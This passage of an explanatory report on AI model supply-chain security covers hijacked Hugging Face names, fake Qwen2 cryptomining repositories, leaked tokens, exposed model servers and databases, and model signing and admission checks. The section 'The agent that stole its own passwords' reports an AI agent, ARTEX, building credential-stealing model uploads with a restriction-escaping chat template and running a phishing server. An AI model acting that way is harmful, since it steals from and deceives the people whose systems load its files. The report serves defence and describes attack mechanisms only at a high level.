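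Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. It marks these models as "verification unsuccessful" and blocks customers from deploying them. That should stop most attacks on names that have been free for a while. But if the scan checks only whether the account exists, an attacker could evade it by registering a deleted name before the next scan. The scan would also need to check the old account behind every redirect, because a transferred model still appears to be available.

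Saraf and Balassiano also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mention no specific change by either. They considered the risk unresolved when they published their findings in September 2025. Hugging Face could remove most of the risk by never letting a new account take the name of a deleted account that had published models. This would barely inconvenience new users, who could choose another name.

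The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models whose account names were free to register. The names appeared in model-loading code, default settings, examples and documentation. Kaggle, Google's data science site, offered several vulnerable models in its own catalogue, so its users could receive an attacker's file without visiting Hugging Face.

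The demonstrations prove that namespace reuse works, but Saraf and Balassiano don't report any criminal use of it. Typosquatting may be easier, because an attacker can invent a plausible name in a minute, whereas namespace reuse requires an abandoned account that people still depend on.

### Uploads that change later

An attacker can also publish a harmless model, let people test and recommend it, and then change it. The November 2026 campaign that hid a Windows program in GGUF files worked partly this way. Düzgün calls the method "plant first and arm later". Hugging Face keeps the earlier versions, so an investigator can reconstruct the change, but a program that requests the newest version receives the altered one.

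Someone other than the account's owner may make the change. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers sometimes leak their access tokens, which work like passwords. An attacker with a token that allows uploads can publish under a respected organisation's name without registering anything. Checking who owns the account would not help the user, because the organisation really does own it.

After the July 2026 breach of its production systems, Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets, hosted applications or its software supply chain (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026).

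### The fake Qwen2 models

In October 2026, Pluto Security described a campaign that used fake models to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article about the findings, reports 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The campaign began in September and came in two waves.

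The attacker presented the files as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models. The intended victims ran Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for serving models on machines with graphics processors. A tiny model is a sensible choice for checking that a new server works, and the person checking may not care much about the quality of its answers. These servers are also valuable to a miner because graphics processors can do the necessary calculations quickly.

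The attack depended on trust_remote_code, the setting that lets a repository's Python code run. If the victim had switched it on, the malicious code ran before any model loaded. It removed rival miners and installed its own mining program, which it disguised as a normal Linux process and restarted if somebody stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so the attacker might still have access to the server after the miner was deleted. A later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the host.

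The most downloaded repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. By 28 October it had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face's automatic checks, which include scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, missed it because the scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the danger was in ordinary Python code.

Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the linked accounts after complaints. A few days later, another 19 repositories appeared. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, the main fake was gone, but a copy under another account was still available. Removing accounts did not keep the attacker away for long, probably because new ones are easy to open.

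The campaign reached real computers. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The researchers also watched nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. But $5,000 is only about 16 cents per download, so most downloads probably never led to a working miner. Pluto Security also warns against counting each download as an infected server.

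The company thinks the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It bases this on comments in the code, the use of Alibaba Cloud servers and the hours when the attacker was active, but it hasn't identified anyone.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier, apparently unrelated fake, a repository found on 30 March that held a 10.2-kilobyte pickle and no weights. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. At the time, each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

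### The agent that stole its own passwords

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which looked like a customised version of Meta's Llama. JFrog, a company that makes tools for managing software, found that the upload contained a credential-stealing program instead of a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation.

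The upload contained three mechanisms for starting the stealer. The first was Python code that would run if the victim had enabled trust_remote_code. The second was a pair of malicious pickles, which PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks. The third was a chat template designed to escape the restrictions on what templates may do. Transformers blocks this too, but some other model-serving programs process templates without those restrictions.

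Once running, the program collected passwords and access keys from the server's settings, along with details of its hardware. It then uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. Many companies allow their model servers to connect to Hugging Face, so the theft could look like normal traffic. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers download from the hub but blocking uploads.

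Fourteen seconds after the model appeared, the program ran on the machine that had created it, then collected and published that machine's secrets. From the leaked secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the campaign came from ARTEX, an AI agent designed for offensive security work and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The leak included the agent's access key for the language model, a database password and its list of tasks. It also showed that the agent was running a phishing server.

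The agent then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to see how a program that loads tokenisers would handle them. Five hours after the first model, the same account, under a new name, released mistral-7b-utterance. It had no weights and no pickle for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. It searched for files and settings that suggested the agent was targeting one particular model-serving platform.

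Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from real victims, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The campaign might have been a criminal's first attempt or a badly run security test. A test would normally have a consenting target, but anyone could access the two models.

### How many malicious models are there?

Published counts range from five to nearly 17,000, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

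In a 2024 study, Zhao and colleagues searched for harmful code in certain model files and in dataset loading scripts, which are small programs that prepare a dataset for use. Their detector extracted the code, traced how data moved through it and compared the result with known attack patterns. Besides the 91 malicious models, it found nine malicious scripts among more than 176,000 datasets, about one in 20,000. The model search covered pickle and related formats, plus one Keras format that can contain code, so it would have missed the fake Qwen2 models, whose malicious code was in separate Python files.

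In a 2025 study, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 potential typosquats, a count that leaves out imitations of less popular models. Only 10.4% of the 1,574, about 164, had suspicious or harmful characteristics. The rest show how often innocent developers choose similar names. The researchers also compared 127,011 organisation names and found 302 that followed a squatting pattern, of which 4.8%, or about 14, showed clear malicious intent.

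*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) gives the largest figure, 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026. The reasons for listing them included dangerous code in saved files, possible backdoors in a model's design and risky operations while it runs. These warnings do not prove that an attack took place, since Hugging Face had also labelled the harmless YOLO models unsafe.

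| Count | What it includes | Found | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Models with malicious code in certain formats | 91 | More than 705,000 models |
| Comparison of names, 2025 | Look-alikes of the 100 most downloaded models | 1,574, about 164 of them suspicious | 1,020,755 models |
| Nguyen and colleagues, January 2026 | Models that Protect AI listed as unsafe | 16,977 | At least 1.4 million repositories |
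| Düzgün, November 2026 | Malicious GGUF models | 5 | 3,273,389 repositories |

Counts also mix tests with attacks. OSV's *MAL-2024-10727* (2024) lists a Python package called huggingface-hubs as malicious but describes it as probably part of a security test. The package's only purpose was to send its author the computer's name, the user's name and a folder location. In a simple count of entries, it has the same weight as a program that steals a company's stored passwords.

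The number of repositories is a poor measure of the number of attackers. The Qwen2 campaign used 31 repositories but probably had one operator. The ARTEX campaign used 13, but nine were tests and two were for storing stolen data, so only two were traps for users. Some abuse involves no models. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that lured players of games such as Roblox towards an infostealer. Counting these pages would multiply any of the smaller totals, but they pose little danger to a company looking for a language model.

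Timing matters too. If a malicious repositories appear each day and each stays online for an average of t days, a scan on any one day will find about a × t of them, even if its detector is perfect. With 100 uploads a month and removal after three days, that is

(100 / 30) × 3 = 10.

A one-day scan would therefore miss 90 of the month's 100 uploads. Zhao and colleagues monitored their copy of the hub for more than three months, which gave them a better chance of catching short-lived models. The ARTEX repositories were already gone by the time of Düzgün's scan two days later.

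For these reasons, the counts can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. That would take continuous monitoring with the same detector and the same definition of an attack, and nobody appears to have published such data.

### Whether developers check what they load

Nguyen and colleagues also searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 listed models. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%) across more than 5,000 repositories. One small model for judging the mood of a text had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories, and developers had built 24 other models from it.

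A model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone runs the program, so the researchers looked more closely at 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They searched for recurring patterns in how the code handled model names, and none of these patterns included a check on where the model came from. The search could have missed a few careful projects because it finds only common patterns, and some companies may check models before their programs request them. But most of the code appears to pass the name straight to the loader and accept whatever the hub returns.

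## Storage and access settings that expose private models

A company can lose control of its own models if its storage gives outsiders access, even if it never downloads anyone else's. Often a link, key or server already gives the attacker access, so they don't need to exploit a programming mistake. The harm depends on the permissions, since an attacker can copy a model file with read access alone but needs write access to replace it.

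### A storage link that worked for three years

Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link to download them from Azure, the company's cloud service. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets people without an Azure account access stored files.

Whoever creates such a link chooses which files it covers, what visitors may do with them and when it expires. Software on that person's computer signs these choices with the storage account's secret key. Azure accepts any link with a valid signature, so it doesn't need a list of existing links and doesn't keep one.

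According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, this link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. The files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said the incident exposed no customer data (Fortune, 2023).

The link also gave visitors full control, so they could overwrite and delete files as well as read them. The models were pickled checkpoints, and Microsoft's GitHub page had instructions for downloading one and loading it with a script. An attacker could have replaced the checkpoints with malicious ones and waited for other researchers to follow the instructions. Wiz doesn't report that anyone did, but the risk was arguably more serious than the leak because it extended to people outside Microsoft.

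The link first appeared in July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended the date to October 2051. A person who just wants the downloads to keep working would probably see an expired link as a fault and a distant expiry date as a permanent fix. Wiz reported the problem in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days later.

An administrator would have had trouble finding the link because the storage account's settings still showed the account as private. Azure can log the use of such links, but the customer must turn on logging for each account and pay more as the number of requests grows. Cancelling such a link requires changing the key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. Wiz recommends keeping public files in a separate account so that a misconfigured link can't expose private ones.

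A bucket, a storage area in a cloud account, can also be open to everyone without a special link. Amazon lets customers block public access to their buckets, but this doesn't stop someone who has a valid key. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 3,343 working Amazon keys in public datasets, 907 of which could list the owner's buckets. The largest accounts held 51.7 terabytes in buckets that blocked public access. Ayrey's team at Truffle Security didn't test whether the keys could also open the files.

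### Access tokens left in code

A developer may paste a Hugging Face access token into a script and later publish the script. Anyone who finds the token then has its permissions.

*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security firm Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face API tokens. The researchers looked for text in the format of a token, then checked with Hugging Face whether each match worked. They found 1,681 valid tokens, of which 655 could write to repositories. Some gave control of the accounts that published the language models BLOOM, Pythia and Meta's Llama 2. To prove they had this control, the researchers created an empty repository called "test" in Meta's account.

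The tokens also gave access to more than ten thousand private models. Some of the tokens were of an older type that Hugging Face had retired but blocked only in the Python library on the user's computer. After a small change to the library, the researchers could still use one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed this after Lanyado reported it, and several large companies cancelled their exposed tokens the same day.

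Ayrey published a newer count after news of Hugging Face's July 2026 breach. A scan of the site's public datasets found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. The total is lower than Lanyado's, but Lanyado searched code rather than datasets, so the difference doesn't show an improvement. About 700 of the tokens had leaked elsewhere and entered the datasets in text collected from the web. Another 63 were published accidentally by their owners.

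Leaked tokens can remain useful for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of a group of credentials of various kinds that had leaked four years earlier still worked in January 2026. According to its summary of the report, GitGuardian also counted over 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys on public GitHub pages in 2025, about as many as the year before.

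The owner of a leaked key has to cancel it, because deleting the published file doesn't remove copies that other people may already have made. Ayrey found one key, for a different service, in 1,131 datasets. Hugging Face emails users when its scanner finds a working secret in their uploads, and it automatically cancels its own tokens for organisations on its Enterprise plan. Many other owners evidently ignore the emails, perhaps because cancelling a token breaks every program that uses it and they no longer know which programs do.

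### Ollama servers open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting makes it accept them from the internet (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*). Ollama doesn't ask for a password, so strangers can then run the owner's models. They can also copy or delete the models (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*).

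Estimates of the number of open servers differ by a factor of more than ten. Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used the company's own scans, and SentinelLABS worked with Censys to add up results over most of a year.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Matches in FOFA | 155,423 |
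| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every server seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | All servers found | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same day | Servers left after removing likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Servers that answered a test question | 1,500 |

The SentinelLABS total includes many servers that were online only briefly, and 36% appeared in the data just once. About 23,000 servers appeared repeatedly, which is close to the one-day figure from Censys. Censys helped collect both sets of data, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Tens of thousands is a better estimate than 175,000 of how many servers an attacker could find today.

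Censys (2026) counted more than 294,000 internet addresses that exposed at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 nine months earlier.

Most open Ollama servers probably have nothing worth stealing. The models that SentinelLABS found most often belong to the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, which anyone can download. But LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports that some servers hold companies' own fine-tuned models, which took months of work, though it doesn't give a number.

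### Model registries without a working login

MLflow is an open-source program for tracking training experiments, and many companies also use it as their model registry. Its login is optional. If a server has no login, a stranger may be able to change which version of a model the company uses without altering any model file.

So far, attackers seem to have been more interested in the credentials that an MLflow server can reach than in the models it stores. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire) describes a 2026 flaw in a function for testing the registry's notifications. An attacker could use the flaw to make MLflow send requests to addresses inside the company's cloud and return the replies. One such address is the metadata service, which gives programs on a cloud machine their credentials. The security company WatchTowr saw attacks within hours of the flaw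 receiving its identifier, CVE-2026-64849. MLflow 3.15.0 fixes the flaw. Rapid7 notes that attackers needed a password if the administrator had turned on the login.

Turning on the login did not always protect a server. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026) describes an earlier flaw. MLflow had combined two web frameworks, and under one common setup, the newer one required a password for only some addresses. If the code found no rule for an address, it let the request through. A stranger could therefore list, start and cancel jobs without a password, even though the login page gave the administrator reason to think the server was protected.

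The developers released a fix in February 2026, but the public record of the flaw didn't appear until May. CrowdSec recorded the first attack on 20 July, then 352 attempts from 129 addresses over 17 days. It classified 79% as attempts to take over the machine and 5% as data theft. These labels are uncertain because the published attack is a single harmless-looking request that doesn't show what the sender planned to do next.

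Far fewer MLflow servers than Ollama servers are visible online. Bitsight's *Lfprojects Mlflow Global Footprint* lists 655 in the United States, 46.39% of the total, which implies about 1,400 worldwide. That figure includes servers that require a login. In an older advisory on GitHub, MLflow's developers recommend limiting both who can reach the server and which stored files it can read. Limiting the files still helps if the limit on who can reach the server fails.

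### Vector databases without a password

A vector database is a server that stores embeddings, and usually the original passages too, for other programs to search. In April 2025, UpGuard (2025) surveyed servers running the Chroma vector database. It found 1,170 on the internet, asked each for a list of its collections and then requested the contents. Without a password, 406 of them (about 35%) returned data.

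Most of the open databases seemed to be experiments with little unique data, but one contained personal details of people who make designs for the online service Canva. Chroma has no login unless the owner adds one, so anyone who can reach an open Chroma server can also change its contents. An attacker could plant a false passage without access to the company's document folder.

Other researchers have found more sensitive material. LeakIX found more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining in an open Qdrant database. Orca Security found medical records, passwords and facial-recognition data on open servers of several kinds. One database held a company's support tickets, in which customers had written their passwords. The researchers used those passwords to log in to customers' accounts on other platforms.

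Orca Security partly blames the original purpose of these databases. Their developers designed them for quick experiments on one computer, where a password would be inconvenient, and expected users to add one before putting the database online. Many users don't, perhaps because the experiment gradually becomes the real service without anyone scheduling time to secure it.

### Platforms that process many customers' files

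A hub or cloud service often processes files from different customers on the same group of machines. It usually runs each task in its own container, but the containers share a host, which may have credentials for the rest of the platform. If code from one customer's file gains control of the host, it may be able to reach other customers' files.

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the attacker uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of the machines that automatically process uploaded datasets. One weakness was in a feature that runs a dataset's own loading program, and the other was in the handling of a configuration file.

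From there, the attacker gained control of the host that handled strangers' files, collected credentials for the cloud and for Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that run containers), and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face doesn't explain which permissions made this possible.

The company closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters will run and arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes, every day of the week. The new rules may matter more in the long run than the two repairs, because a platform that processes anyone's files will probably run hostile code again, and the damage will then depend on what that code can reach.

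### Why machine-learning teams share so much

Inside a company, the riskiest arrangements often exist to save time or disk space. Suppose 30 engineers use the same 20 public 14-gigabyte models. Separate copies for everyone would take up 8.4 terabytes, while one shared copy of each model takes up 280 gigabytes. The team therefore keeps a shared cache, and the first job that needs a new model downloads it there. Every job must be able to write to the cache, so any job can usually replace a model that somebody else's job will load.

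The team could let only one trusted program add models to the cache. This would make the cache safer, but an engineer who wants to try a new model on Friday evening might have to wait until Monday for someone to approve it.

Training jobs also save their checkpoints to a shared volume, so that another machine can take over after a failure. Giving every job write access to the whole volume is easiest, but Clark warns that one run of ENCFORGE could then encrypt every model there. A separate folder for each job would limit the damage, but somebody would have to set up the permissions and change them whenever two people wanted to work on the same model.

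Jobs also need an identity to request files. They can use a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. A team that runs hundreds of short jobs a week will be tempted to use one service account for all of them and let it read every model. If the account's key leaks, every model is exposed, and the access logs won't show which job the attacker copied the key from. Ayrey found 8,557 working keys for Google service accounts in public datasets. One of the accounts had the Owner role, which gives almost complete control of a cloud project.

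Credentials that expire quickly are less useful to an attacker if they leak, but they work poorly for long training runs. Azure limits one type of storage link to seven days, so a three-week run would need at least three links. If a renewal failed overnight, the job might be unable to save its next checkpoint. Detailed logging can also be expensive. A job that reads a million image files 30 times makes at least 30 million storage requests, and the company may have to pay to record each one.

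Some teams also give a container access to the Docker socket so that it can start other containers, perhaps one for each training job. Access to the socket gives the container control of the host, and ENCFORGE's operator tried to use this to get from Langflow to the rest of the disk. A separate program that starts only approved kinds of job is safer, but somebody has to build and maintain it.

None of these delays is very long, but engineers notice them every week and may never see an attack, so permissions tend to broaden.

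### What one notebook's credentials could expose

Suppose the insurer has a small machine-learning team that keeps all its files in one storage bucket. The engineers work in notebooks, which are web pages where they write and run code in small pieces. Every notebook uses the same service account, which can read, write and delete anything in the bucket.

One engineer testing a new claims model has left the notebook open to the internet without a password, which is a common mistake according to LeakIX. An attacker finds the notebook and copies the service account's credentials. The sizes in the table are invented but plausible for a team of this kind.

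| Folder | Size | What the engineer needs | If the attacker reads it | If the attacker changes it | If the attacker deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past claims, with experts' labels | 300 GB | Read all | Customers' details leak | The next model learns from false labels | The team can't retrain its models |
| Pickled training checkpoints | 1,200 GB | Read and write 100 GB | Unfinished models leak | Training machines may run the attacker's program | Weeks of training may be lost |
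| Twelve approved models | 168 GB | Read one, 14 GB | The insurer's models leak | The insurer may pay false claims | The claims service fails when it next restarts |
| Policy index and its passages | 1 GB | Nothing | Internal documents leak | Staff get false answers | Document search stops |
| Cache of public models | 280 GB | Read all | Nothing secret leaks | Other jobs load an altered model | The team must download the models again |
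| Backups of the approved models | 168 GB | Nothing | The same models leak | A restored model may be a false one | The team can't restore its models |

The engineer needs to read 694 gigabytes and write to 100. The shared account can read, change and delete all 2,117 gigabytes, about 21 times as much as the engineer needs to change.

At one gigabit per second, copying the twelve approved models would take about 22 minutes. Deleting files could be much faster, since the attacker only has to send commands. An attacker who wants a ransom would probably delete the backups first.

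Changes to a model would be the hardest to notice. If the attacker replaced an approved model under the same file name, the registry would still list the same version, and the claims service would load the attacker's model the next time it restarted.

An attacker who changes a checkpoint could also gain the permissions of the training job that loads it. If that job can read the customer database, so can the attacker, even if the notebook's service account can't. PyTorch's weights-only mode would normally prevent this, unless the team has switched it off.

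If the notebook instead had its own account, with only the permissions in the third column, the attacker could not access the backups or replace an approved model. The attacker could change or delete only the engineer's own 100 gigabytes of checkpoints, but could still copy every past claim, because the engineer needs to read them all to test the model.

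## Signing, pinning and admission checks for model registries

The insurer's claims service could detect a replaced model by checking the contents of the file instead of relying on its name.

### Fingerprints and exact versions

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop at the end it begins ef537f25.

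There are more possible files than SHA-256 fingerprints, so some files must share one, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. An attacker who wanted a harmless model and a malicious one with the same fingerprint would need about 2¹²⁸ guesses, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second.

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a file by its hash. On Hugging Face, every saved change to a repository has a 40-character hash, computed from the files and their history. A program that requests this hash gets the same version even if the owner has since uploaded another. Requesting "main" doesn't pin the version, because that name always refers to the newest one. A label such as "v1.0" doesn't pin it either, because the owner can move the label to another version.

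Pinning protects against later changes by an attacker and against namespace reuse, but it doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious. Someone who pinned one of Mir2k's GGUF models on 25 November would have avoided the altered chat template but would still have had the hidden Windows program on their disk.

The pin also has to cover everything the model loads. In the Transformers flaw reported in June 2026, the configuration file pointed to code in a second repository, which the attacker could have changed at any time. Keeping a copy of the pinned files guards against their owner deleting them, and recalculating their fingerprints after each download checks that the hub sent the right files.

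A fingerprint is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy source. If the lab publishes it on the same web page as the model, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both.

### Signing a repository of three files

A digital signature connects a fingerprint to a publisher. The publisher creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Making a signature requires the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

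In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the standard works with any model format and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.

Suppose the lab publishes a model as three files. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened:

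| File | Contents | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 14 GB of weights | 7c1e… |
| config.json | The model's design and settings | b402… |
| chat_template.jinja | The chat template | 19fd… |

Signing and checking take five steps:

1. The lab's software calculates the fingerprint of each file.
2. It writes the three names and fingerprints in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the lab's private key and saves the manifest and signature together as model.sig.
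4. The insurer's software uses the lab's public key to check the signature on the manifest.
5. It calculates the fingerprints of the files it downloaded and compares them with the manifest. It loads the model only if everything matches.

Suppose an attacker changes one byte of model.safetensors. The file stays the same size and the SafeTensors loader still accepts it, but its fingerprint is now e85a…, so step 5 fails. If the attacker also changed the manifest to match, step 4 would fail because the lab signed a different manifest.

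If the attacker instead adds a Python file called modeling.py, the three original fingerprints stay the same, but the check fails because the insurer's software finds four files where the manifest lists three. However, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, the notes for the standard's main software library, users can choose to ignore unsigned files, which would let modeling.py through. Removing a file also makes the check fail. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this by removing config.json from a signed model, and the next check reports a mismatch.

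Red Hat points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, users could combine signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old configuration. Signing only the weights is worse. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata that succeeds when the signature doesn't cover those files. A signature over the whole release prevents this attack if the user checks the signature when running the model.

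At an assumed one gigabyte per second, hashing this model takes 14 seconds. An 800-gigabyte model would take more than 13 minutes, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, explains that software can hash parts of a large file in parallel.

The insurer must also decide in advance which models to accept. An attacker can delete model.sig so that the model looks like one the lab never signed, or sign an altered model with a different key. The software should therefore refuse any model without a valid signature from the lab. An attacker could also supply an old version that the lab signed but later withdrew, which would pass every check unless the insurer had pinned a newer one.

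### Signing with an account instead of a permanent key

A thief who copies the lab's private key can sign anything in the lab's name. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, reduces this risk by replacing the permanent key with a short-lived one.

An employee of the lab logs in with an account from a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new public key. The employee's software signs the manifest and records the signing in a public log. Sigstore can add entries to this log but can't change or remove them without detection. Anyone checking the model later needs to know which account should have signed it.

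Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. If nobody watches it, the log will still help investigators after an attack but won't give the lab an early warning.

If the same credentials can both upload and sign models, an attacker who takes over the lab's account can also sign models in the lab's name, so the lab should use separate credentials for each. A thief with an upload token, like the Hugging Face tokens that researchers found in public code, could then replace the lab's files but not produce a valid signature for them. Many labs will be tempted to have one automated system upload and sign models, but an attacker who controlled that system could do both.

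### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key or account signed these bytes and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the publisher is honest or the model harmless. Mir2k could have signed the models that contained the hidden Windows program, and the signatures would have been valid.

A signature also can't reveal changes made to a model before it was signed. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between.

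A publisher can sign other claims too, such as which data went into the model or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, not whether it is true. CoSAI responds that users can stop trusting a publisher who turns out to have lied. This gives a well-known company a reason to be truthful, but it does little to deter an attacker who can open a new account in a few minutes.

CoSAI also says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this is true only for users who check the signature and know who should have made it.

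### Signed originals and unsigned conversions

If the lab signs its SafeTensors files but the insurer downloads someone else's GGUF conversion, the insurer can't use the lab's signature to verify the download. The converter could sign the GGUF file, but that would only identify the converter. It wouldn't show that the file is a faithful conversion of the lab's weights.

One way to check a converted model is to repeat the conversion and see whether it gives exactly the same file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. All of them lacked details of the build environment, such as which compiler built the conversion program and with what settings. GGUF has no field for this information.

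These details matter because the conversion rounds numbers. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change the resulting 4-bit number.

The researchers then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of the repositories. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce any file in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. After they worked out the missing compiler setting and, for some models, how the publisher had compressed each array, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly. Most of these converters seem to have done what they claimed, at least from the 16-bit version onwards, but four repositories are a very small sample.

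An approximate comparison is much weaker. Liu and Tsai found that scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary differences between computers. In a model with seven billion weights, that is 14 million. Their statistical test did not detect a more targeted change at all.

An easier option is for the insurer to download the lab's signed weights and convert them itself. It should then test the converted model, because an attacker can design weights that behave well at full precision but badly after compression, and even a conversion done honestly would reproduce that attack.

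### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI, which calls NGC the first major model hub to do this. IBM signs models in its Granite family but describes the feature as experimental. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OpenSSF standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. The signing library was still labeled "alpha" in October 2025, which may discourage cautious companies.

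Nobody appears to have measured what share of Hugging Face models have an OpenSSF signature. The nearest figure is older and concerns a different method, in which developers sign each change to a repository rather than the whole model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million changes made on Hugging Face in 2023. Developers had signed about 1,240 of them, and Hugging Face showed only 296 of those signatures as valid, or about one for every 6,800 changes.

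The same study found a much higher signing rate at Maven Central, the main public source of Java software, where signing is compulsory. Publishers there signed 97.1% of files in 2023, but only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. The others often failed because a key had expired or was missing. On Docker Hub, which distributes containers, publishers signed only 1% of versions, but every signature was valid because the signing tool checks the signatures it makes. News of major attacks had no clear effect on how often people signed. A hub that wants signed models should probably require signatures and provide a tool that makes them correctly, rather than rely on news of attacks to increase signing.

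A high signing rate can also be misleading. Ruoti (2026) found that most signed changes in a sample of 16.1 million from GitHub carried the platform's automatic signature, not one the developer had chosen to make. If a hub signed every upload automatically, the signature would show that the file came from the hub, but it would not stop an attacker with a stolen upload token from uploading a malicious file.

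Signature checking seems to lag behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but companies still have to set up the check themselves for when a server downloads one. Sigstore has released a tool that checks model signatures in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines (Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*).

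### An admission process for the insurer

Most models on public hubs have no signature that the insurer could check, so it needs its own procedure for deciding which models to let in. A reasonable one has six steps:

1. **Quarantine.** One machine, the only one allowed to contact public hubs, downloads an exact version of the model. It records the fingerprints, checks any signature and stores the files where no other server can load them.
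2. **Scan.** Software checks the files for dangerous pickles, Python code, unusual chat templates and data that doesn't belong to the model.
3. **Convert.** An isolated machine with no passwords or network connection opens any pickle in PyTorch's weights-only mode and saves the weights as SafeTensors. If the insurer needs GGUF, it makes that file from the SafeTensors version.
4. **Test.** The engineers run the converted model on another isolated machine, with the chat template they intend to use.
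5. **Approve.** Someone who didn't request the model checks its source, licence and test results, then signs a manifest of the final files with the insurer's own key.
6. **Promote.** A program copies the approved files to the registry. Production servers load only models with the insurer's signature.

The insurer has to sign the converted files because conversion changes them, so the lab's signature no longer matches. This also means the production servers have one signer to check instead of dozens.

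| Step | What it stops | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Later changes by the publisher; altered copies of signed models | A model that was malicious when the insurer downloaded it |
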